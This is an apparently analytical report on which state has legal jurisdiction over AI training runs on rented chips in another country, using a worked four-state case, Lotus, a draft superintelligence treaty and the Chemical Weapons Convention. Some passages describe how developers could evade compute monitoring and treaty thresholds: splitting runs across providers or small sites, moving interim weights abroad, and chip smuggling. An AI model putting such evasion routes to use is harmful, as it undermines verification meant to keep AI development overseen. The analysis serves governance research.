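# Where a Cross-Border Cloud Training Run Legally Takes Place

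## How a rented training run works and which states it touches

A training run is the entire computation that sets an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A large run uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The developer, the company that designs and orders the run, can rent these chips from a cloud provider instead of owning them, and the chips can be in a country where neither company has its headquarters.

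Companies now routinely rent chips across borders. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway through a British provider, Nscale, as Morales reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026). Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, signed as the customer. Tencent, another Chinese technology company, plans to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at Nscale's site in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). More Chinese AI companies were looking for Nvidia capacity outside China in November 2026, according to three unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

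The Norwegian deal involves five states. The building is in Norway, the provider is British, the parent company is Chinese, the subsidiary that signed is Singaporean, and the company that designed the chips is American. Each state can cite a fact, which lawyers call a connecting factor, that ties the deal to its own law. Contracts and courts can manage this overlap for most purposes. It becomes a serious problem when a group of states agrees to limit AI training and other states stay out, because the choice of connecting factor then decides whether the agreement covers a given run.

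### The companies behind "the cloud"

"The cloud" can cover six separate parties. A landowner owns the site, and a building operator keeps the power, cooling and locks working. Another company may own the chips. The provider connects the chips into a usable system and rents out time on it. A reseller may buy that time in bulk and sell it to the customer, which in a training run is the developer. One company can fill several of these roles, and its roles can differ from site to site. Nscale has about 1 gigawatt of active and contracted capacity at its own sites and 165 megawatts in colocation (space in other companies' buildings), according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026).

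*Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019), published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), calls a cloud service "layered" when the provider owns only some or none of the resources it sells and is itself another company's customer. The buyer may not know which layers are involved at a given time, and providers commonly change subcontractors mid-contract. The guidance covers only the contract between the provider and the end customer. It leaves out resale and subcontracting, which are separate agreements between different companies and may be governed by different laws.

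Research on AI governance tends to combine these roles. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, uses the single label "operator" for companies that run a site and companies that sell cloud computing from it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses "data center operator" for whoever is responsible for the site and leaves institutional details aside. This simplification is fair in a study of market shares or monitoring technology, but less suitable for a lawyer who has to name a party in an order. Richardson and colleagues found a government or company from another country in some role in 537 of the 775 projects, and they could not identify any operator from public sources for 53% of the projects.

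The parties to a rented training run differ in their ability to halt it. The building operator can cut the power, but that cuts off every tenant on the same supply. The provider can revoke one customer's access and leave the others running. A reseller can close the account it sold. A chip owner that has leased out its chips may have no faster remedy than a claim under the lease. From here on, "provider" means the company that rents the capacity to the developer and controls access to it. The provider state is where that company has its headquarters, the host state is where the data center stands, and the developer state is the home of the developer or, if the developer is a subsidiary, of its ultimate parent.

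### From the contract to the finished weights

A run starts with a contract, and at that stage only payments and commitments cross a border. According to UNCITRAL, contracts for standard cloud services often name the law of the provider's home state and send disputes to its courts. Such a clause settles which law governs a dispute between the two companies, but it does not displace public law. Mandatory rules of several states may apply whatever the contract says, and one ground for applying them is the location of the equipment.

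The provider also learns who its customer is at signing. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments should use providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks against money laundering. Providers already collect legal names, bank details and tax identifiers, and in some cases identity documents. A provider state could therefore require its companies to check large customers and turn some away. Subsidiaries make this harder. Dina reported in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (2026) that Nscale's filing for a US stock market listing did not name ByteDance, which accounted for nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. Nscale presumably knew whose subsidiary it was dealing with, but an official with only the filing would not have known.

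Next, the developer's engineers log in from abroad and send commands into the host state. Export controls on physical shipments do not cover this step because no chips move. A US rule of November 2026 therefore requires a licence for remote access by customers in China and some other countries, as Faisal reported in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026). The provider can record internet addresses, access times and device identifiers, although Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information. The developer state has more direct power over the engineers, at least while they work on its territory.

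The engineers then upload the training data. Providers measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes bill for it, but they do not normally inspect customers' code or data. A state can prohibit certain data from leaving its territory. Such rules usually protect personal or other sensitive information, so a developer that trains on public text could probably proceed without breaking them.

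Once the chips start computing, very little needs to cross a border for weeks. Outsiders can observe this step better than any other. The provider knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, and it can measure power draw and the traffic between machines. From these figures it can estimate how much computing the customer has done and reasonably guess whether the job is training. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified which of ten model architectures an AI job used with 95% accuracy, based on data from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They add that the test jobs were more uniform than real ones would be, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Work that a customer deliberately disguises would be harder still to classify.

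The host state can see the building and its electricity supply, send inspectors, cut the power or seize the machines. Another state would ordinarily need the host state's consent to do any of this there.

During the run, the developer's software saves interim copies of the weights so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. These copies also weaken any order to stop, because a developer with a copy abroad can resume the run there and is only delayed. If the host state shuts down a 90-day run on day 60, and the developer has already sent the copy from day 59 abroad, it needs 31 more days on a similar cluster to finish. Heim and colleagues describe a customer who deliberately trains part of a model with one provider and continues with another, so that neither sees a total amount of computing above the legal limit. They propose monitoring the rate of computing as well as the total.

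When training ends, the developer downloads the weights. Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes and take about 75 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second. The provider's meter would record the transfer, but if the developer encrypts the file, its size would be almost the only sign that it contains a model. Once the download finishes, the developer keeps the model even if the data center is shut down or the account is closed.

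Once training is finished, the developer may sell the model, offer it as an online service or keep it for its own work. Data center professionals quoted in 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese report from August 2026, say Chinese AI companies commonly compromise by training abroad, where the strong chips are, and running the finished model on weaker chips at home. The report also relays a claim by the White House official Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained on a cluster of GB300 chips in Thailand. A state where the developer sells its model can see the product and forbid the sale, but by then the training is over, and if the developer never sells the model, there is no sale for a state to forbid.

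### What an agreement would limit

Several groups have drafted international agreements to limit AI training. One of the more detailed is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and found bans that start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

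FLOP measure work already done or planned, but an inspector in a data center needs to measure how fast the chips could work. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to monitoring. A run on 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the other limit, 10^24 FLOP, even at the fairly optimistic speed that the drafters assume.

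Under the ban, a member must not conduct such runs or permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction." Article II of the draft defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction." Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions," which suggests that the drafters meant more than territory, though how much more is unclear. States commonly claim authority over conduct on their soil and over their own nationals abroad, including companies, and a rented run can easily involve conduct in one country by a company from another.

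If every state joined, the gap would hardly affect whether a run is legal, because some member would always be responsible and the members would only have to settle which of them inspects. If some states stay out, a developer can look for a combination of places and companies that no member's duty covers. Heim and colleagues saw this risk for rules on providers, which they expect to fail without wide adoption because the work would move to laxer jurisdictions.

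Scher and colleagues hope that a coalition led by the United States and China would draw in nearly everyone else. In their draft, they presume that members will refuse to sell AI chips to states that stay out. In the commentary, they accept that non-members could still rent chips inside member states, under monitoring, and mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this is the only one of the eight proposals with any restriction on cloud access for non-members. These provisions concern non-members that rent chips inside member states. The treatment of a member's company that rents out chips located in a non-member state depends much more on what "within its jurisdiction" means.

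### The worked case

In this simple example, each possible legal location of a training run is a different state. A developer in State D rents 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days. The chips are in State H, the provider has its headquarters in State P, and the developer later sells the finished model in State M. P and M belong to an agreement that bans runs of this size, but D and H do not.

| State | Tie to the run | Member? | What the state can act on directly |
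|---|---|---|---|
| D | Home of the developer | No | The developer, its engineers, the weights if they come home |
| H | Location of the data center | No | The building, the power supply, the chips |
| P | Home of the provider | Yes | The provider's managers and their control over access |
| M | Market for the model | Yes | Sales, and customers on its territory |

The H100s also tie the training run to the United States, where their designer, Nvidia, is based. The case does not specify whether the United States is a member.

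The size of the run follows from a formula in Heim and colleagues: peak speed, multiplied by time, multiplied by utilization. Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average, since they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, and the case assumes a utilization of 40%:

20,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

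The 40% is an assumption. Heim and colleagues use 34% in a similar estimate and Scher and colleagues use 50%, which would put the run at about 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP respectively. The number format matters more. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the draft agreement counts the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so the same chips over the same 90 days could count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. TPP barely changes with the format because the shorter numbers cancel out the higher speed.

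At 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the run uses about twenty times as much computing as the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would ban the run and two more would subject it to licensing or monitoring. At the assumed speed, it would pass the limits quickly, reaching 10^22 FLOP after 21 minutes and the banned amount, 10^24, after 35 hours. A member that learns of the run at the end of the first week would therefore already face an interim copy trained with almost five times the banned amount.

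A developer that could not build the cluster can still do a run like this by renting. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 20,000 would have cost about $625 million, not including the building.

Two variants change one fact each. In the first, H is a member. H, which physically controls the chips, then has a duty to stop the run, and D's refusal to join matters much less.

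In the second, the developer splits the run over data centers in three countries and coordinates them as one, a technique called distributed training. Each site holds about 6,700 chips and performs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a host state that counts only the computing on its own soil counts a third of the run. The sites are also harder to find by satellite. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The single site in State H would draw about twice that, while each of the three smaller sites would fall below it.

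## What international law lets a state regulate

All four states in the worked case have some tie to the run. International law separates a state's power to make a rule for the run (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its power to act on that rule (jurisdiction to enforce). ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a guide for US judges, defines jurisdiction to enforce as the power to get people to obey a law, by force if necessary, or to punish them for breaking it. For example, State P could make it a crime for its companies to rent out chips for a banned run anywhere in the world, but its police still could not enter the data center in State H.

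### The Lotus judgment

The leading case on this distinction arose from a collision at sea on August 2, 1926, between the French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt*. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked its French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore to give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison for manslaughter. France objected that only French courts could try an officer for his conduct on a French ship on the high seas. The two governments took the dispute to the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, the Permanent Court of International Justice, which decided it in 1927.

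France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it only had to avoid breaking one, and the Court agreed. It found no general ban on applying national law to people and acts abroad. States have "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by specific prohibitions. France also pointed out that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions, and inferred that they accepted a duty not to. The Court answered that rare prosecutions showed only that states had held back, not that they felt obliged to. By the same reasoning, the fact that few states have tried to regulate AI training runs abroad does not show that international law forbids it.

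The Court was much stricter about enforcement. Unless custom or a treaty permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory. This rule covers even investigations. The Court said a warship would break international law if it came upon a collision and sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. Turkey complied with the rule because its police arrested Demons on Turkish soil.

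In the worked case, P and M therefore cannot send inspectors into H or switch off the chips there without H's consent. At home they can fine companies, freeze bank accounts and arrest a manager who passes through the airport. P can also order the provider's managers in P to revoke the developer's access, which would soon stop the run in H. This order is probably lawful under *Lotus*, since P compels only people on its own territory. It would be harder to defend P's own agents hacking into the data center to stop the run, though lawyers disagree about why. *Scenario 23*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, describes a debate over whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on intervention.

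*Lotus* is a somewhat uncertain authority today. The judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided the case. Judge Loder thought in dissent that a state's criminal law could not reach a foreigner's acts abroad, except for offences against the state itself or its security or credit. Later practice has moved partway towards his view. The Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary by a private body of US judges, lawyers and scholars, requires a "genuine connection" between a state and whatever it regulates. A state that wants to regulate a training run abroad would therefore be wise to rely on one of the recognized grounds below rather than on the freedom in *Lotus* alone. The ban on enforcement abroad is much less controversial.

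### The recognized grounds for making a rule

**Territory.** Section 408 of the Restatement (Fourth), reproduced in *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, part of an online casebook on H2O, recognizes a state's power to make law for "persons, property, and conduct within its territory." Not all of the conduct has to happen there. The 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* required conduct "wholly or in substantial part" within the territory.

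The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) applies this ground to computers. It draws on experts' views of how international law applies to cyber operations, which the Tallinn centre gathered over several years (Jensen, 2018). The manual does not bind states, but they often consult it. Under its rules, a state has authority over the computers in its territory and may treat an online activity as territorial if it begins or ends there.

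H clearly has a territorial claim, since the computation happens there. D has one too, because the engineers who start and steer the run send their commands from D. P's claim is weaker. The provider's staff may assign the chips and control access from P, but those acts only make the training possible.

**Effects.** Section 409 covers conduct abroad that "has a substantial effect" within the state. The 1987 edition also covered conduct intended to have such an effect. Nobody in M buys or uses the model during the 90-day run, so the run has little effect there in that time. M could rely on the developer's plan to sell under the 1987 wording, but under Section 409 it might have to wait until the model arrives, after the training is over. A court might well accept an effect that is about to happen, though.

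**Nationality.** A state may regulate what its nationals do, even abroad. Rule 10 of the Tallinn Manual, which the slides *The Tallinn Manual and the Law(s) of Cyber Conflict* quote in part, applies this to nationals who act online. Companies are nationals too, as Richardson and colleagues point out. D can therefore regulate the developer and P can regulate the provider, wherever the chips are. Lawyers usually assign a company to the state where it is incorporated, so P's claim is safest if the provider has its registered office there as well as its headquarters.

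**Protection of the state.** The 1987 edition also allows a state to regulate certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is "directed against the security of the state" or against a few other state interests. The usual examples are spying and counterfeiting the state's currency. An ordinary commercial training run does not fit because the developer is not directing it against anyone.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would change this for its members. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and Article II requires members to assume that any unauthorized AI development above the limits aims to create it. On that assumption, the run in the worked case threatens every state on Earth, and every state could legislate against it. But D and H have not accepted the assumption, and a ground that every state can invoke does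 not help to choose between states.

Any state may also punish a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, no matter who commits them or where. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that members could explore extending the category of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek superintelligence at humanity's expense. No such crime exists yet, and a commercial developer would presumably deny having that aim.

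None of these grounds depends on where a machine was designed, so the United States needs a further argument to apply its law to Nvidia's chips in H.

### Why the run has no single location

In *Lotus*, the alleged negligence took place on the French ship and the deaths on the Turkish one. The Court called these two elements legally inseparable, because without either one there would be no offence. It concluded that each state could exercise jurisdiction over "the incident as a whole". This is concurrent jurisdiction, in which several states may lawfully regulate the same conduct. A rented training run has a similar structure, because it needs both the commands from D and the chips in H to produce weights. D and H can therefore each regulate the whole run, not just the part on its own soil.

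The Court also cited the case of John Anderson, a British seaman who killed someone aboard an American ship. Britain refused to hand him over to the United States. It claimed jurisdiction without disputing that the United States had it too. In the worked case, P is in much the same position as Britain, because its national has acted in a place that belongs to another state.

Loder's dissent offers a way to pick one location for the training run. He placed an offence where the offender is at the time of the act, and called it a legal fiction to place it where the effect occurs. That would put the run in D, where the engineers are. But Loder accepted the fiction when the act and the effect are directly linked, as when someone fires a shot across a border. A command that starts 20,000 chips in another country seems similar to that shot, so even this stricter theory might put the run in H.

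General international law thus gives no single answer to where the run takes place. D, H and P can all make rules for it from the start, and M can do so at the latest when the model reaches its market. Those rules may contradict one another. A valid legal claim also does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that control also depends on a state's power to enforce its rules, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

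States can settle by treaty which of them has jurisdiction, and after *Lotus* they did so for collisions on the high seas. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now allows only the flag state or the accused sailor's own state to prosecute. Demons was a French officer on a French ship, so today only France could try him. If an officer were serving on another state's ship, both states could still prosecute.

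### Which runs are "within its jurisdiction"?

A treaty on AI training could make a similar choice, but the draft by Scher and colleagues does not clearly do so. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP by each member and "any entity within its jurisdiction". A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve some smaller runs in writing. The coalition's technical body can propose new thresholds, and its head can impose urgent changes for 30 days without waiting for approval.

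The draft defines neither "entity" nor "jurisdiction", and its articles support different readings of the second term. The wording of Article I suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond territory, but the commentary on Article VIII uses the word to mean a place when it describes a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Article V also favors a territorial reading, because it requires members to keep all large chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" in declared facilities that inspectors can visit, and a state can guarantee this only on its own territory.

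If "territory" in Article IV means where the computation happens, only H would have to stop the run, and H has not joined. P's provider could keep serving banned runs as long as it used data centers in non-member states.

The grammar of the sentence supports a different reading, in which the "entity" must be within the member's jurisdiction but the run need not be. The provider has its head office in P, so it is within P's jurisdiction even in a purely territorial sense. But P must only stop the provider from *conducting* the run, and the developer is more plausibly the one doing that, because it designs, orders and steers the training. The provider supplies the equipment, just as a company that rents out a truck does not ordinarily conduct the move. P could therefore argue in good faith that the only entity conducting the run is in D.

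Reading "jurisdiction" as nationality would not help much. It would also cover companies that have a member state's nationality but operate from elsewhere, which matters if the developer is from a member state. The doubt about "conduct" would remain for P's provider.

The widest reading covers every entity that a member may lawfully regulate on any ground. M would then also have a duty, because of the expected effects on its market. It would break the agreement as soon as a developer in D passed 10^24 FLOP, even though M has no real power over that developer. This reading is hard to defend, because a duty not to permit something makes sense only for a state that can prevent it.

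| What the phrase covers | Must P act? | Must M act? | Must H act, if it joins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation on the member's territory | No | No | Yes |
| Companies on the member's territory | Only if renting out chips counts as conducting the run | No | Same doubt as for P |
| Companies with the member's nationality | Same doubt | No | Only if a company from H conducts the run |
| Every entity the member may lawfully regulate | Yes, if the run affects or threatens P | Yes, with little power to do so | Yes |

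The doubts about H matter less than the table suggests. If H joined, Articles V and VII would require it to declare the cluster and let inspectors check that nobody uses it for banned training, regardless of who "conducts" the run. P has no such backup while the chips are in a non-member state.

Human rights law provides a rough precedent. The European Convention on Human Rights requires member states to protect the rights of "everyone within their jurisdiction". In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights read this phrase as mainly territorial, with exceptions such as effective control of foreign land. A treaty that protects people from governments is not a close match for one that restrains companies, but together with Article V, the ruling makes a territorial reading the most likely.

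Under Article XI, disputes go to the coalition's Executive Council, so a court might not decide the matter. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. If P were one of these two states, it could block a reading that required it to restrain its own cloud providers.

A paragraph in Article VIII addresses this problem for research by forbidding members to assist prohibited research, including by funding it, hosting it or providing controlled chips. According to the commentary, the paragraph is meant to keep each state responsible when the activity spans several jurisdictions. But the article covers such things as new training methods, and a run that merely applies a known method on a larger scale is not obviously research. Article IV has no matching paragraph.

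Another clause of Article IV, by contrast, does not mention jurisdiction. It requires a member that discovers a run above the limits to report it and halt it. Read literally, the clause would require M to halt a run in H. M can send the report, but under *Lotus* it cannot act in H to halt the run unless H consents or some other rule permits it.

### How the draft treats states that stay out

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Article I declares that only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, but this creates no duty for D or H. In practice, the restriction depends on what members do, such as refusing to sell chips. The draft encourages but does not require members to help detect dangerous AI activities in non-member states.

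Members, by contrast, consent in advance to some enforcement on their own territory, which is the kind of permission *Lotus* requires. When the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each member accepts up to 20 such inspections a year on its territory. Even if H were a member, this deadline would be rather slow for the worked case, because at the assumed speed the cluster performs about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, or 70% of the amount that makes a run illegal.

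Against a non-member such as H, the draft provides for trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members can impose the first three using only their domestic powers. As a last resort, Article XII authorizes "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These would take place on H's territory without its consent, so they need a separate legal basis. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

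Self-defence is a weak basis for stopping the run in the worked case. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The draft refers to "pre-emptive actions", a form of self-defence that many states reject. Members would promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, but H would have made no such promise. This makes P's authority over its provider more valuable, because P can interrupt the run with an order to managers on its own territory, without relying on self-defence.

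### The wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is more precise about who must stop whom. Elsewhere it too uses a broad phrase. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a London organization that helps states carry out treaties, describes a duty in Article VI to keep toxic chemicals to peaceful uses on a state's territory "or anywhere under their jurisdiction or control". Article VII(1), on national laws, divides the duty into three parts:

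- On its territory, and in any other place under its jurisdiction as international law recognizes it, a state must prohibit banned activities by both natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (such as companies).
- In any place under its control, it must not permit those activities.
- For banned activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality", it must extend its criminal law to cover them.

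If an agreement on AI training copied this article, the territorial part would cover the computation only if H joined. If H did not join, the part about control would not cover the computation either, because it concerns places that the state itself controls, such as occupied land. When a company from P leases a hall in H, the company, not P, controls the hall.

The part about nationals would require P to punish its own citizens if they took part in the run abroad. It would not require P to punish the provider, which is a company, because it covers only natural persons. P may still choose to regulate the provider's conduct abroad under the nationality principle. The negotiators may have left companies out because some legal systems do not apply criminal law to them, and because a company's nationality is easier to dispute than a person's.

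This omission probably weakens a ban on chemical weapons less than it would weaken a limit on rented training. Making a chemical weapon requires people at the site, and some of them may be nationals of a state that has to prosecute them. A cloud provider, however, can staff a data center in H entirely with local employees and assign no citizens of P to the developer's account.

The Convention also forbids states, in Article I, to assist anyone in any way in a banned activity, and Article VII(1) requires them to extend that prohibition to people and companies on their territory. If an AI agreement copied both provisions, a manager who approved the rental from an office in P would be assisting a banned run on P's soil, and P would have to intervene. The provider could avoid this by moving the decision to an office in H. To cover that case, the drafters would have to extend the rule on nationals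 abroad to companies, and make it forbid supplying computing for a banned run as well as conducting one.

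## The location of the data center

Under the simplest rule, a training run takes place where the chips are, regardless of where the engineers work, where the companies are headquartered or where the weights go afterwards. Only Norway would be accountable for a run on ByteDance's chips in Norway, and the run in the worked case would take place in H.

This territorial rule is the most likely reading of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It also assigns a run at a single site to a single state, which general international law does not do. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, calls territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and points out that small states have it too. A host state could, for example, require an audit of the developer's algorithms and data before allowing training to start.

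### The argument for the host state

The case for using this rule in an agreement rests on four claims:

1. A large training run needs a large site, which is easy to see and slow to build.
2. Only the host state can send in inspectors, cut the power or seize the chips without another state's consent.
3. The duty to stop a run should fall on the state best able to stop it.
4. Developers cannot easily take their runs to a state that stays out of the agreement.

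The third claim is hard to dispute. The others need some qualification.

A host state can find an ordinary data center without satellites, because the builder has to request a grid connection and usually a permit. Norway also requires operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. But a site is this easy to find only while nobody has a reason to hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards in preference to searching for secret data centers. According to the paper, covert sites would probably be hard to detect, and a developer could spread a banned run over several smaller sites.

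One proposal for declared sites is a low-tech inspection, in which inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. States could start this immediately, but only if the host state grants access to the building. The count would not reveal who is using the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location does not settle this either, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. The territorial rule does not depend on the customer's identity, since a run above the limit is illegal whoever orders it. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips are doing, and the provider's records are more useful for that than a physical inspection.

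Only the state where the data center is located can stop a run by physical force, but the provider can also stop it by closing the account from abroad. The host state may also give up part of its control by agreement, as when it agrees to host a "data embassy" for another government's servers.

Chips can also leave the host country. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues use, $3 billion would buy almost 100,000 H100s, nearly five times as many as in the worked case's cluster. The trade figures do not show whether the hardware ever ran in a Malaysian data center or only passed through the country. Either way, a host state that monitors data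 centers but not its border could lose track of a lot of computing capacity.

### Which states host the chips

If nearly all large sites were in a few countries, an agreement among those countries might be enough. Lehdonvirta and colleagues were the first to try to map where the public cloud is located, meaning computing capacity that any customer can rent on demand. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They listed every "cloud region", a cluster of connected data centers in one area, and noted which Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They also interviewed ten experts, three of them from the providers.

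"Compute North vs. Compute South" identifies 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered the AI chips covered by the study. It groups countries by the quality of those chips. The "Compute North" consists of 17 countries with the A100 or the H100, which are suited to training. The "Compute South" consists of 13 countries with only the older V100, which is adequate for running finished models. All other countries form a "Compute Desert", where the cloud providers studied offered no AI chips.

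China had more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22. But it had none of the nine regions with H100s, the best of these chips. Eight of those were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

The census acknowledges a weakness that is serious for the present purpose. It counts regions, not chips, so a region with 100 H100s counts as much as one with 20,000. Providers treat chip counts as highly confidential, and none of the interviewees would or could give a figure. They generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips, smaller providers and clusters that companies build for themselves.

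Newer estimates, which count computing capacity, show a much larger American lead. According to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate dates from October 2026 and includes Chinese-made chips. It relies on customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The same article puts the American share of new capacity in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

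Smuggling makes such figures less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total.

| What is counted | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| Cloud regions with H100s, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
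| Computing capacity added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

These shares look encouraging for an agreement led by the United States and China, which together would host more than four fifths of the capacity. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that concentration reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

But a developer that wants to evade the agreement needs only one cluster, not a large share of the world's chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, other countries have about 3 million, enough for about 150 simultaneous runs like the one in the worked case. Even if members hosted 99% of the total, the remaining 1% would be enough for eight. This calculation is rough because the 17.1 million and 18% figures cover different periods,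 and many of the chips are busy or scattered over small sites. It still suggests that members' share of world capacity is a poor measure of how well a territorial agreement would work. A better measure would be the size of the largest cluster for rent in a non-member state.

### Building a new site and renting an existing one

A training run is harder to move if the destination lacks the chips, because somebody has to build a data center there, and the wait for electricity is often the main obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modeled what makes a country attractive for these projects and found that speed matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime. A company should be willing to pay at least twice the American price for power if that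 lets it open a year earlier.

The fastest builders can build a data center in months. The AI company xAI said it built the first phase of its Colossus cluster in Memphis, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024. This is probably close to the minimum, because xAI moved into an existing factory building. If a developer lost its site halfway through the 90-day run in the worked case, waiting 122 days for a new one would more than double its schedule.

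An agreement has to last for years, though, and new sites will open in that time. The United Arab Emirates ranks beside the United States at the top of Carnegie's list, largely because major projects move fastest in these two countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of capacity by region, lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India. Adding South Korea, Canada and Brazil brings the total to almost 24 gigawatts. Companies often announce more than they build, and according to the forecast, such large projects are riskier outside the United States and Europe. But the cluster in the worked case draws only about 20 megawatts, so a tenth of the announced capacity could power more than a hundred clusters of that size.

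War could slow the Gulf projects. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could hold up data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it would probably not derail the global build-out.

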